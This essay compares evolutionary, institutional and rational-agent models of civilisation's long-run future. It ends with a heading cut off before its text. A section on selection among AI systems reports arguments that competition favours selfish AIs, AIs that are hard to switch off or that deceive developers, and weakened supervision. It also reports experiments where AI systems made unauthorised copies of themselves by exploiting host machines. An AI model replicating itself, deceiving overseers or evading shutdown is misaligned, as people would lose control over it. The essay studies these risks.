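# Whether long-run futures are better modelled by evolutionary and institutional dynamics or by rational agents

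## What it means to model the future of a civilisation

Philosophers, economists, historians and, more recently, AI researchers have asked what decides the path of a civilisation over centuries or longer. One school answers that selection among competitors decides it, so whatever spreads fastest ends up everywhere, whether or not anyone wanted it. Another points to institutions and inherited culture, which shape what people do and which nobody steers. Others expect that a single agent or coalition will at some point know what it wants and have the power to get it. Each answer relies on a model, a simplified account of the causes of change that can be used to work out which futures are likely. The choice of model matters in practice because someone who dislikes the forecast would need to respond quite differently depending on which model is right.

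Imagine a dozen states that compete for trade and territory. One starts to run its factories through the night, and fifty years later every surviving state does the same. A historian might explain this by choice: ministers saw their neighbour's output rise, weighed it against the workers' broken sleep, and changed the law. Competition could also explain it, without any ministers making that comparison. States with night shifts made more guns and goods, and they took land and customers from the others until hardly any day-shift states remained. This could happen even if every minister and worker would have preferred a world in which factories close at dusk. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

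Real cases tend to combine rational choice with evolutionary and institutional dynamics. Japan's Meiji government, which came to power in 1868, set out to copy the West, which looks like a clear case of choice. But Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, who study why Japan and China built different states in the second half of the nineteenth century, argue that geopolitical concerns decisively shaped the divergence. If they are right, Japan's leaders chose to copy the West largely because of rivalry between states.

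### The rational agent

An explanation by choice needs an account of the chooser. The usual account comes from decision theory, which restricts how an agent's preferences fit together but not what the agent wants. It defines a rational agent as one whose choices fit a single complete, transitive and stable ranking of outcomes, and who maximises expected utility under uncertainty. Expected utility is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out completeness, transitivity and independence as formal conditions, and a long-run model also needs stability over time.

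- Completeness: the agent ranks any two options, or counts them as equally good. A government breaks this condition if it can neither rank two more literate citizens against two more who reach the age of sixty nor call the two results equal.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, ranks C at least as high as A. A state that prefers monarchy to republic, republic to empire and empire to monarchy breaks it.
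- Independence: mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into two options leaves their order alone. A state that prefers a canal to a railway also prefers a coin toss between canal and drought to a coin toss between railway and drought.
- Stability over time: the ranking of outcomes stays the same, so that plans change only when the agent learns something. A parliament that resolves to keep a forest standing for fifty years, and votes in year ten to fell it on the same information, breaks this condition.

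The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. An agent with circular preferences swaps A for B, then B for C, and then gives up C plus a little money to get A back. Each trade fits its preferences, but it ends up with what it started with, minus the money. Some philosophers reply that circular preferences need not be a mistake, because different features can be decisive in different comparisons, such as speed between two cars, safety between the next two, and beauty between the last pair.

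People often violate independence in one version of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s. They first choose between $2,400 for certain and a draw from a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many go for the larger prize. The second choice differs from the first only in that 66 of the tickets now pay nothing under either option, instead of $2,400. If u is the value a person puts on a sum, and u($0) = 0, taking the certain money requires 0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500), and going for the larger prize requires the reverse, so no assignment of values fits both choices.

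John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what an agent gains in tidiness by meeting the conditions. Add to completeness, transitivity and independence a technical condition called continuity, under which some mixture of a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as any outcome between them. An agent's preferences among lotteries then satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by

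EU(L) = Σ p_k u(O_k),

where p_k is the probability of outcome O_k. Suppose a state is indifferent between a treaty and a war that it has three chances in four of winning. On a scale with defeat at 0 and victory at 1, the treaty has a value of 3/4. For a forecaster this is a great economy. Anyone who knows u and the agent's beliefs can derive what the agent will do in situations that nobody has yet seen.

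However, the theorem concerns preferences at a single moment, and over a thousand years the stability of preferences probably matters more than the other conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats expected utility as a theory of how people should decide, and notes that classical economics often uses it as a theory of how they do. A forecaster needs the descriptive version, and arguments that people ought to have transitive preferences are weak evidence that they have them.

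A model should distinguish between different kinds of failure of rationality. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked, which is different from ranking them as equally good. Many philosophers think that rationality permits such gaps, and most decision theorists require only that one could fill them without violating the other conditions. Inconsistent preferences are a more serious failure. They run in a circle, change with the wording of the question, or reverse as time passes. The parliament with the forest is an example of time inconsistency, which means making a plan that one will later prefer to abandon despite learning nothing new.

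### Selection

Competition also has conditions. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, a summary that *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls perhaps the most commonly cited: individuals differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal success), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population changes. Selection, in general terms, is change in a population because some inherited or copied variants spread faster than others. If the state with night shifts grew because of a lucky harvest, its successors inherit no advantage for selection to act on.

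Lewontin pointed out that the principles require neither a particular mechanism of inheritance nor scarcity. Traits can be inherited through culture as well as genes, and two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Peaceful states that settle empty land at different speeds would also satisfy the principles.

Selection can also act at several levels at once, and in opposite directions. Lewontin gives the example of a set of genes in house mice that get into more than their share of a carrier's successful sperm. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, and a small population dies out if a sterility gene takes over. A working practice might similarly spread between firms in a state while weakening the state. Anyone who proposes a selection model of history therefore has to say what varies and what gets copied. Lewontin complained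 that biologists had plenty of theory about selection above the level of the individual but virtually no direct evidence for it.

The replicator equation puts the idea in mathematical form. Let x_i be the share of type i in the population, f_i its growth rate, and f_mean the average growth rate, with each type weighted by its share. Then

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f_mean).

A type's share of the population grows in proportion to both its current share and how far its growth rate exceeds the average. The share therefore grows slowly while the type is rare, and slowly again when the type is nearly universal, because the average is then close to the type's own growth rate.

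Suppose a new type starts at 1% of the population, and its growth factor at each discrete step is 10% higher than that of everything else. The ratio of new to old starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 at each step, so the new type reaches half the population when 1.1^n = 99, which gives n ≈ 48. It has only about 9% at step 24 and reaches 99% by step 96. With an advantage of 1%, reaching half takes about 460 steps.

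Strategies can spread through imitation, without anyone dying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a result by Karl Schlag on imitation. Each player compares results with another player picked at random and, if the other did better, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. A population of such imitators follows the replicator equation, so the same equation can describe spread by conquest or by copying. The equation leaves out invention, because a type that is absent at the start stays absent. It also treats shares as continuous quantities, which suits bacteria better than governments, because 1% of roughly two hundred states is only two states, and one bad war could eliminate both.

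### Institutions and cultural evolution

The night shift depends on labour law, on customs about who looks after the children, and on streets that are safe at four in the morning. North (1991), in *Institutions*, defines institutions as "humanly devised constraints" on political, economic and social interaction, both formal, such as constitutions and property rights, and informal, such as taboos and codes of conduct. An institution is thus a lasting set of rules that shapes what people and organisations have reason to do. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) separates institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organisations such as firms, parties and churches, which are the players. He argues that piratical organisations will appear where the rules reward piracy.

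Cultural evolution is change in beliefs, skills and norms as people copy some variants more than others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution* includes institutional rules among the things people transmit, so the informal part of an institution is also part of culture. The term covers more than selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), most work in the field tracks how the frequencies of cultural traits change, and few researchers believe that ideas copy themselves in the way genes do. People rebuild what they learn and choose whom to learn from. Lewontin allowed in 1970 that inheritance might be cultural, but in 1999 he and Joseph Fracchia argued that culture has no real counterpart to reproduction or natural selection, and that the analogy leaves out social power. Their objection is strongest against models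 that need faithful copying, and weaker against the simpler claim that some practices spread because their users prosper.

### What makes one model better than another

A good model predicts outcomes, but a correct prediction may not show which explanation is right. Both explanations of the night shift predict the same end, and conquest and imitation can both produce the same curve on the way there. The explanations make different predictions about a practice that benefits whoever adopts it but leaves everyone worse off once all have it. Such a practice spreads if competition decides, but not if a coalition with power over all the states does. The fate of states that refuse also helps test an explanation by conquest, which requires that they shrink or vanish.

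Some models predict only probabilities. Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, proposes that a higher level of technology raises the chance that a state or culture survives. Testing such a claim requires many cases, and history supplies few. *Historical Contingencies in the Evolution of States and Their Militaries* argues that war, in particular, involves too few players for the law of large numbers to hold, and that small shocks inside a tightly integrated army can grow into large ones.

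A good model also shows which interventions would change the outcome, and the two explanations of the night shift imply very different ones. If ministers chose it because they misjudged its costs, better information might reverse the decision. If competition imposed it, a minister who closed the factories at night would only take one state out of the competition. A treaty or a change in what the practice earns might work instead. North similarly complained that standard economics described how markets operate but not how they develop, and he asked, "How can one prescribe policies when one doesn't understand how economies develop?"

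The effect of selection also depends on the timescale. The type with a 10% advantage needs 48 steps to reach a one-half share. If a new technology wipes out the advantage after 20 steps, the type stops at about 6%. Assadi argues that technology in the modern world changes too fast for the best-adapted institutions to take over, so selection looks weaker than it may prove to be if technical change ever slows. A selection model could then fail for the twentieth century but hold for the next ten thousand years, while a model of deliberate choice does the opposite, so recent history is limited evidence for which model better describes the long run.

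### Combining the models

The rival explanations are compatible. Suppose each state would most like to be the only one with night shifts. Its second choice is that no state has them, its third is that every state does, and its last is to be the only one without them. A rational minister introduces night shifts because the state does better with them whatever its neighbours do. Every minister reasons the same way, so every state ends up with its third choice. The ministers are rational agents responding correctly to competitive pressure.

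If ministers never think, but states with better results spread, the outcome is the same as if the ministers had reasoned carefully. Ethan Akin proved a general version of this in 1980. In a symmetric two-player game where every strategy is present at the start, the replicator equation eliminates in the long run every strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. An observer who saw only the surviving states might think their ministers had reasoned carefully.

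The resemblance may be limited, since avoiding dominated strategies is a small part of having a complete and stable ranking of outcomes. Akin's result also depends on the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes learning rules that require more reasoning from individuals than imitation does but still fail to eliminate dominated strategies in some games. North also doubted the mechanism in economic life. He argued that people act on mistaken models of the world and typically receive feedback too poor to correct those models.

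### How many agents, and how consistent

Debates about the long run often fail to separate how many agents hold power from how consistent each agent is. A single world power could have a clear goal or muddled ones, and so could each of many rivals.

| | Consistent preferences | Inconsistent preferences |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | A world government with a fixed ranking of outcomes | A world government whose aims change with each succession, or with the wording of a referendum |
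| Many agents | Rival states in an arms race, each with its own fixed ranking | Rival states whose aims change with each election |

The ministers with their night shifts belong in the lower left. Each is perfectly consistent, but together they produce a result that all of them rank below one they could have had. Making each agent more consistent therefore does not give the group a purpose. A single agent may also lack a stable direction. In experiments people quite often report that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and someone with such preferences could in principle rule the world. Some writers expect a Choice Transition, when deliberate steering comes to outweigh every other force in history. For the same reason, this would require a steering agent or coalition that goes on wanting roughly the same things.

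The remedies also differ. Many rivals, each with consistent preferences, need an agreement that each has reason to keep. A single ruler with inconsistent preferences does not need such an agreement, but the official who drafts the questions put to the ruler, or decides their order, may have more influence over the future than the ruler.

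## The view that selection will decide the future

People who expect selection to decide the future start from the idea that a ruler's preferences, consistent or not, matter little in the long run if rivals who want other things can replace the ruler. They accept that states, firms and individuals make plans, but they expect the plans that survive to be those that helped their makers grow, fight or sell, whether or not anyone likes the result.

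### Which futures count as evolutionary

For Assadi, an evolutionary future is one that competition brings about and almost no one would have chosen. It must differ significantly and persistently from the world that the dominant actors would have made if they could have set its course before the competition began. It need not be worse than that world. A future in which competition produced a world full of healthy, contented people would qualify if almost no one would have chosen it beforehand.

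Assadi treats a bargain as a way of choosing the future, even if no party gets what it wanted. Suppose half the world's states want dense cities everywhere, the other half want wilderness, and they settle on cities in the north and wilderness in the south. This future counts as chosen because it lies within the range of deals the states would have accepted at the start. Competition that someone sets up for a purpose, such as an election, is also a tool of choice rather than a case of selection. The rivalry between the states that drove each other into night shifts is different, because nobody had arranged it and it served no common purpose.

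Assadi also sets extinction aside, although rivalry between states may make nuclear war more likely, and asks what happens if humanity survives and keeps competing. Ending competition would not be enough for humanity to choose its future, because even a perfectly united world could choose little about it without foreseeing the effects of its decisions. Assadi leaves open whether anyone could ever know enough to foresee them.

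### Two ways for competition to fix the outcome

Competition might settle into a lasting equilibrium. In the past, new technology kept changing what it took to win, so winners did not stay dominant. Farming societies displaced foragers, and industry then transformed the farming societies. If invention one day runs out, the practices that work best at that final level of technology could stay dominant indefinitely.

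Competition might also change what the actors value. Assadi's example is a world run by digital minds, which can copy themselves and which others can modify to suit a task. The minds that do their jobs best get the most copies, so later generations might concentrate better, enjoy work more or fear failure more. They might also lose traits that do not help, as whales lost their feet. Such changes could come quickly. A variant with a 10% advantage needs 48 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. That would take 1,200 years at 25 years per human generation, but only seven weeks for minds that copy themselves daily.

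The chance of reversing the outcome later depends on which mechanism produced it. A coalition that gained enough power could break up an unwanted equilibrium. But if competition had already changed everyone's values, the coalition would use its power to pursue the new values.

### Why the present may be a poor guide

Many practices in the modern world seem to bring no competitive advantage. Assadi mentions that many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and that some constitutions and features of world religions have lasted without any obvious advantage. If selection were as strong as its believers say, we might expect it to have removed more such things.

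Selection has not finished shaping behaviour, partly because people are currently rich. A household with ten times what it needs to survive can spend a tenth of its income on opera and still raise as many children as its neighbours. At subsistence, the same spending would lead to deaths. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push it back down to subsistence. Technical change also alters conditions too quickly for selection to finish. As Assadi notes, the complaint that generals always fight the last war makes sense only if the next war will be very different.

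In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) adds that human preferences are poorly adapted to the environment people now live in. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly any men do. If technology and society stayed the same, Bostrom expects that people would evolve a direct desire for descendants or an aversion to birth control, unless cultural change produced these attitudes sooner. He cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, whose women have nine children on average. But the attitude spreads only if the children keep it rather than leave the sect and abandon it.

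Slow reproduction has also helped to keep people rich. A couple can produce about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to mature. An upload (a computer emulation of a particular human brain) could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would need no childhood. Bostrom points out that even settling space at the speed of light would not supply enough resources for unlimited copying. The volume within reach grows eightfold between year 100 and year 200 of such an expansion, while a population that doubles every year grows by a factor of about 10^30. This is a strong argument that unlimited copying would end in poverty, but it does not address whether future societies would permit such copying.

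### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that pay but that nobody wants. Strong coordination between many actors could do the same by agreement. A strong advantage of defence over attack would let a group ignore its competitors in safety. If G, C and D stand for the three conditions and E for an evolutionary future, then

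P(E) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C | no G) × P(no D | no G and no C).

Assadi gives no numbers. With invented inputs of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, the bound is about 29%. Adding an invented 10% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first lowers it to about 26%. Assadi concludes that anyone who dismisses the possibility of an evolutionary future must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. Moderate confidence in each condition can be enough for this. Someone who thinks each is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones fail, gets a bound of 0.8%. But a low bound does not make an evolutionary future unlikely, because a world government might have the power to stop competition and not use it.

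The formula also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail, and Assadi says the bound follows only if one accepts this assumption. I doubt the three conditions are exhaustive.

- Competition might lead somewhere that people would have chosen anyway. If educated populations win wars, rivalry spreads schools.
- Selection might stay too weak to steer anything, because technology keeps changing or because luck decides who survives. Nobody would then choose the future, but competition would not drive it either.
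- Agents might copy whatever strategy is most competitive and keep their original aims.

The calculation therefore lacks a fourth factor, the probability of an evolutionary future given that all three conditions fail. If it is 0.6, another invented number, the 29% falls to about 18%. Accounting for duration would raise the estimate. Assadi observes that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left to life on earth. The first factor should therefore be the probability that no lasting world government arises, which is higher than the probability that none arises at all.

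### What competition might remove

Evolution has so far produced minds, language and reason, and some people infer that it will go on producing good things. Bostrom calls this the Panglossian view. He replies that observers would see a successful past even if life had failed on 99.9% of the planets where it began, because no one exists to observe the failures. Even if the rise of intelligence was close to inevitable, the trend could still reverse.

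In one of his scenarios, the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to separate the abilities of uploaded minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload that needs arithmetic once a month buys time on an arithmetic module, then hires another module for language, and finally one that makes its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient, and competitors displace them over time. The remaining economy may be immensely productive but contain nobody who is conscious.

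This requires that consciousness can be removed without loss of performance. If every system able to do the work of the decision module is conscious, selection cannot remove consciousness. Bostrom also concedes that abilities may have to fit together so closely that the most efficient bundle of them is about the size of a human mind, but he sees no compelling reason to be confident of that.

His other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, needs no assumption about consciousness. The workers are aware, but love, games, art and conversation have disappeared because they take time away from work. Endless drudgery to improve the eighth decimal of some measure of output might maximise fitness. Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a costly signal of quality, like the peacock's tail, but finds it hard to rule out. I think the case for constant work is stronger than the case for drudgery. Competition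 may determine how many hours these minds work without determining how the work feels, and a mind that loves improving the eighth decimal could well outperform one that hates it. Bostrom offers both scenarios as reasons to be agnostic about where evolution leads, not as predictions.

### Hanson on space and on the past

The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to the settlement of space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). As Assadi presents it, an uncoordinated civilisation spreads outwards, and its members gradually adapt to colonise as efficiently as possible. Those who use resources for anything except copying themselves and claiming more space lose out. Suppose one lineage turns each new star system into a hundred ships, while another builds ninety and uses the remaining material for concert halls. If they start in equal numbers and every ship founds a settlement, the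 first lineage outnumbers the second by about 194 to 1 after fifty rounds. Agents whose main goal is reproduction may eventually dominate the universe. The concert halls could survive where their owners can defend them, but only in a small share of the settled systems.

Hanson thinks that the past supports this way of forecasting. In *Will Design Escape Selection?* on Overcoming Bias, he grants that plans and designs noticeably changed the details of history, but claims that competition and selection best explain most of its overall trends. The competitors include species, cultures, empires, towns, firms and political factions. He complains that people change models when they become hopeful. H. G. Wells, for example, relied on selection for the dystopia of *The Time Machine* and on conscious planning for the utopia of *Things to Come*. Hanson also sees governments as products of competition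 between parties, cities and nations, so he doesn't take regulation as evidence that a society has escaped competition.

The essay does not test the claim trend by trend, and Hanson's account of recent centuries does not fit it well. He explains changes in slavery, democracy, religion, fertility and leisure by rising wealth, which he thinks returned people to the attitudes of foragers. On this account, people changed their attitudes as they became rich, and no variant had to outbreed or conquer another. Falling fertility is even the opposite of what one would expect from selection for many descendants. Hanson could answer that competition created the wealth, and that forager attitudes will last only as long as the wealth does. That is reasonable, but it makes recent history an exception to the claim rather than evidence for it. He also doubts that design can prevail over selection in the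 end, because he expects governing structures to decay.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI systems rather than distant descendants. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. By selfish he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which lets them leave more cubs of their own, but this doesn't make them immoral.

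Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI agents will meet Lewontin's three conditions. They will vary, because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. They will resemble their predecessors, because developers adapt earlier versions and, even when training a system from scratch, reuse successful architectures and training data. And they will succeed unequally, because users adopt some and drop others.

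The second premise, applied to AI, depends on which traits make a system spread. Useful systems spread, but Hendrycks points out that systems that only appear useful, or that are hard to switch off, can spread too. An agent whose company tells it not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. Competition also weakens supervision. After an agent has worked for months without errors, checking its work looks like a needless expense, and a firm that keeps paying for it falls behind. Once AI systems develop their own successors, people have less influence over each new generation, and many generations might pass within minutes.

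Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes. Let z be the value of the trait, w the number of copies an individual leaves, and d the difference between a copy and its original. Then

change in z_mean = [Cov(w, z) + E(w d)] / w_mean.

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all agents are willing to break the law (z = 1) and half are not (z = 0). Copying is exact, so d = 0. Each willing agent leaves 12 copies, and each of the others leaves 10. The covariance is 0.5 and the mean number of copies is 11, so the willing share rises by 0.5/11, from 50% to about 54.5%.

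Hendrycks's historical evidence concerns safety properties. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and became more capable and harder to understand. This is decent evidence that developers give up transparency for performance under competition. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems become selfish, since opaque systems can be perfectly obedient. Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly. He says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, but that kind of selfishness is much less alarming than systems deceiving people and seizing power.

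### The domestication reply

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich answered him in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They draw on later work by Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolutionary processes as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development is far from the standard Darwinian case because companies borrow improvements from their competitors, whereas an animal inherits its features from a small number of parents. Engineers also make large changes at once, with some idea of their effects.

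Most importantly, people decide which systems to copy. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and aggressive dogs often die early or never breed. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally, so they meet Lewontin's conditions, yet the result is close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks establishes selection in the minimal sense but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. The Price equation can be used to illustrate this. If developers withdraw many of the agents that break the law, so that agents willing to break it leave 8 copies instead of 12, the willing agents' share falls from 50% to about 44%.

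A clever enough system might realise what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich respond that such a system must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They add that for selfishness to evolve by Darwinian selection, it would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it. I find this a convincing defence of their claim about selection. It does little to show that people are safe from deceptive systems, and they explicitly do not rule out other catastrophic scenarios.

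Domesticated AI systems can also be dangerous. An army that breeds them for lethality fully controls their reproduction, much as some breeders select dogs for viciousness. In this case the reply leaves the wider view of the future largely intact, because the breeders compete too. Every army might prefer a world without such weapons and still develop them because its rivals do. Each general chooses deliberately, like the ministers with their night shifts, and the result could fit Assadi's definition exactly. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that market competition can produce outcomes that no participant intended. So competition between firms and states could determine which machines exist, even if none of them wants to dominate.

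### Evolvable AI

The biology and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have since argued in *Evolvable AI* that domestication may not last. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. An example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a digital environment in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra produced parasites and evolutionary arms races, though only inside a sealed environment.

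The two sides disagree about how close current methods come to this. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Boudry replies that the system is a breeder scenario because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He seems to be right about this example.

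Boudry is less convincing about control. Müller and colleagues object that farmers select animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect whether farmers can control them. They argue that developers, by contrast, select AI systems for cognitive capacity, and that people can control animals only because people have more of it. Boudry answers that chess computers have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so our control over it is weak evidence that we could control agents that can write and run code.

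Developers have also published many models in a form that anyone can copy and modify, so hobbyists, platforms and criminals all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval crops and dog breeds, which thousands of people shaped without a central plan, and argues that such varied preferences make it less likely that all lineages will converge on one dangerous type. This argument depends on the breeders wanting different things, since having thousands of them offers no protection if they all need the same trait to stay in business.

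In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that even careful breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 runs, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the failure, and cannot select against a fault that never appeared. They also cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and exploited weaknesses in host machines to make unauthorised copies. They concede that evolution did not cause this behaviour. Selection also requires variation, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses reproduce without any source of it. The experiments make a transition to uncontrolled evolution more plausible but do not show that one has begun.

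If selection among AI systems did begin, it could move fast. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Boudry himself thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually reproduce in the wild, and agrees that attempts to destroy them would favour those hardest to destroy. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and security software, with obedient AI systems helping the defenders. Müller and colleagues fear that evolvable AI could replace or dominate humans.

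Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Regulators could base the measurements on Lewontin's conditions: how many copies run without a person's approval, how much those copies differ in ways they pass on, and whether the differences affect which of them get copied again.

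## The view that institutions and culture will decide the future

Many rules last for centuries without affecting which competitors spread, so selection has nothing to act on. The British drive on the left and the French on the right, and neither country has taken land or customers from the other because of it. Each rule persists because every driver has reason to do what the other drivers do. People who expect institutions and culture to decide the future think much of history works like this. On their view, a practice can last without being the fittest available, and it can change without anyone choosing to change it, as pronunciation does over a few hundred years.

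Hodgson's *Evolutionary Economics* places this view between two kinds of standard economic theory. Firms in the textbook theory of perfect competition take prices as given and ignore one another's reasoning, while those in much of game theory reason at length about what the others think they think. Evolutionary and institutional economists assume that people are somewhere in between and rely on habits and rules of thumb. Their view overlaps with the selection view. Thorstein Veblen, who wrote of "evolutionary economics" as early as 1898, held that selection acts on institutions as well as on individuals. The two views differ mostly in how strong they take selection to be, compared with everything else that keeps rules in place or changes them.

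### Increasing returns and the urn

Path dependence means that a long-run outcome depends on early, possibly accidental, events. A standard illustration is an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two reds and one black, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. If that ball is red too, the chance rises to 3/4.

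Suppose that n draws produce k reds. Every order in which this can happen has the same probability, k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives

P(k reds in n draws) = 1/(n + 1).

After 100 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The share of red balls settles down in the long run, but it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1.

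Early draws matter far more than late ones. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 3/4 chance of ending up with the majority, and if the first ten are red, the chance is 2047/2048. The thousandth draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who arrived late and saw the share of red balls holding steady at 71% might well look for an advantage that red does not have.

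The economist W. Brian Arthur applied models of this kind to competing technologies in the 1980s. Some technologies have increasing returns, meaning that they become more attractive to the next user as more people use them, for example because spare parts and repair shops become easier to find. If a technology with 60% of the users attracts more than 60% of the newcomers, its share can no longer settle at just any level. Suppose the chance of adding a ball of each colour to the urn is proportional to the square of that colour's share. When 60% of the balls are red, the chance that the next one is red is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, and in the long run one colour makes up nearly all of the urn.

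A better technology can still win in these models. In a version where quality as well as share affects each colour's chance of growing, red has a quality weight of r and black has a weight of 1. With the original urn's unsquared shares, any lasting advantage makes red's share tend to 1 from any starting point. With squared shares, a large urn tends towards red only if red's share is above 1/(1 + r). For an advantage of 10%, that threshold is about 48%, so a better technology whose share has fallen to 40% will probably keep shrinking. The case against selection therefore depends on how steeply returns increase, not just on whether early luck mattered.

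Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) uses the layout of typewriter keys as its example. Typists learned the layout that offices had, and offices bought the machines that typists knew, so the layout outlasted the mechanical problems of the early machines. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a much better layout was poor. Their objection casts more doubt on QWERTY's inferiority than on its persistence. If the alternatives are about equally good, selection between them is weak and an early lead determines which one prevails.

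Political events can determine which technical standard prevails, sometimes by accident. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), the Gauge Act of 1846 settled Britain's "gauge war" between railways. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory accelerated the spread of a single standard, although the war was not fought over railway gauges.

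North extended the idea to institutions. A legal code is expensive to set up, and once it exists, lawyers and officials learn to work with it and people sign contracts expecting others to follow it. The code also creates organisations that depend on it. Complicated tax law, for example, creates work for tax advisers, who then have reason to lobby against simplifying it. People who lose from a rule may not blame it, because they have inherited many mistaken beliefs about how the world works. North's account explains more than the keyboard example, because few people have a stake in defending a keyboard. It also explains how a rule could last for generations while making a society poorer.

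### Copying the majority and copying the successful

The urn says nothing about why people copy one person rather than another. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson built mathematical models of this in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). In one of them, people are more likely to adopt a common practice than its frequency alone would suggest, which Boyd and Richerson call conformist transmission. For a simple case, suppose that each young person looks at three adults picked at random and does what most of them do. If p is the share of adults who follow a practice, the share in the next generation is

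p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

A practice at 60% rises to 64.8%, and one at 40% falls to 35.2%. A practice at 1% falls to 0.03%, because hardly anyone sees two people who follow it. The type with a 10% advantage that spread from 1% under the replicator equation would disappear almost at once under this rule. Copying the majority is often sensible, as when a newcomer does not know which berries are safe. But it preserves bad customs as well as good ones, and it can keep neighbouring groups different even when people move between them.

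When people copy the successful, new practices can spread even if few people follow them at first, as with the imitators who follow the replicator equation. However, learners often cannot tell which of a successful person's habits caused the success, so they also copy many that did not. Boyd and Richerson discuss the Pacific island of Pohnpei, where men gained prestige by bringing enormous yams to feasts. If people learn from others both to grow large yams and to admire them, the yams can become much larger than anyone needs for food.

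The people others copy most may have few children. A teacher with one child and thirty admiring pupils could pass on more of her habits than a farmer with six children. Boyd and Richerson suggested that small families might spread partly in this way, because the most influential positions tend to go to people who spent their early adulthood on education rather than on raising children. A habit can then spread through a culture even though the people who adopt it leave fewer descendants.

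### Hanson on cultural drift

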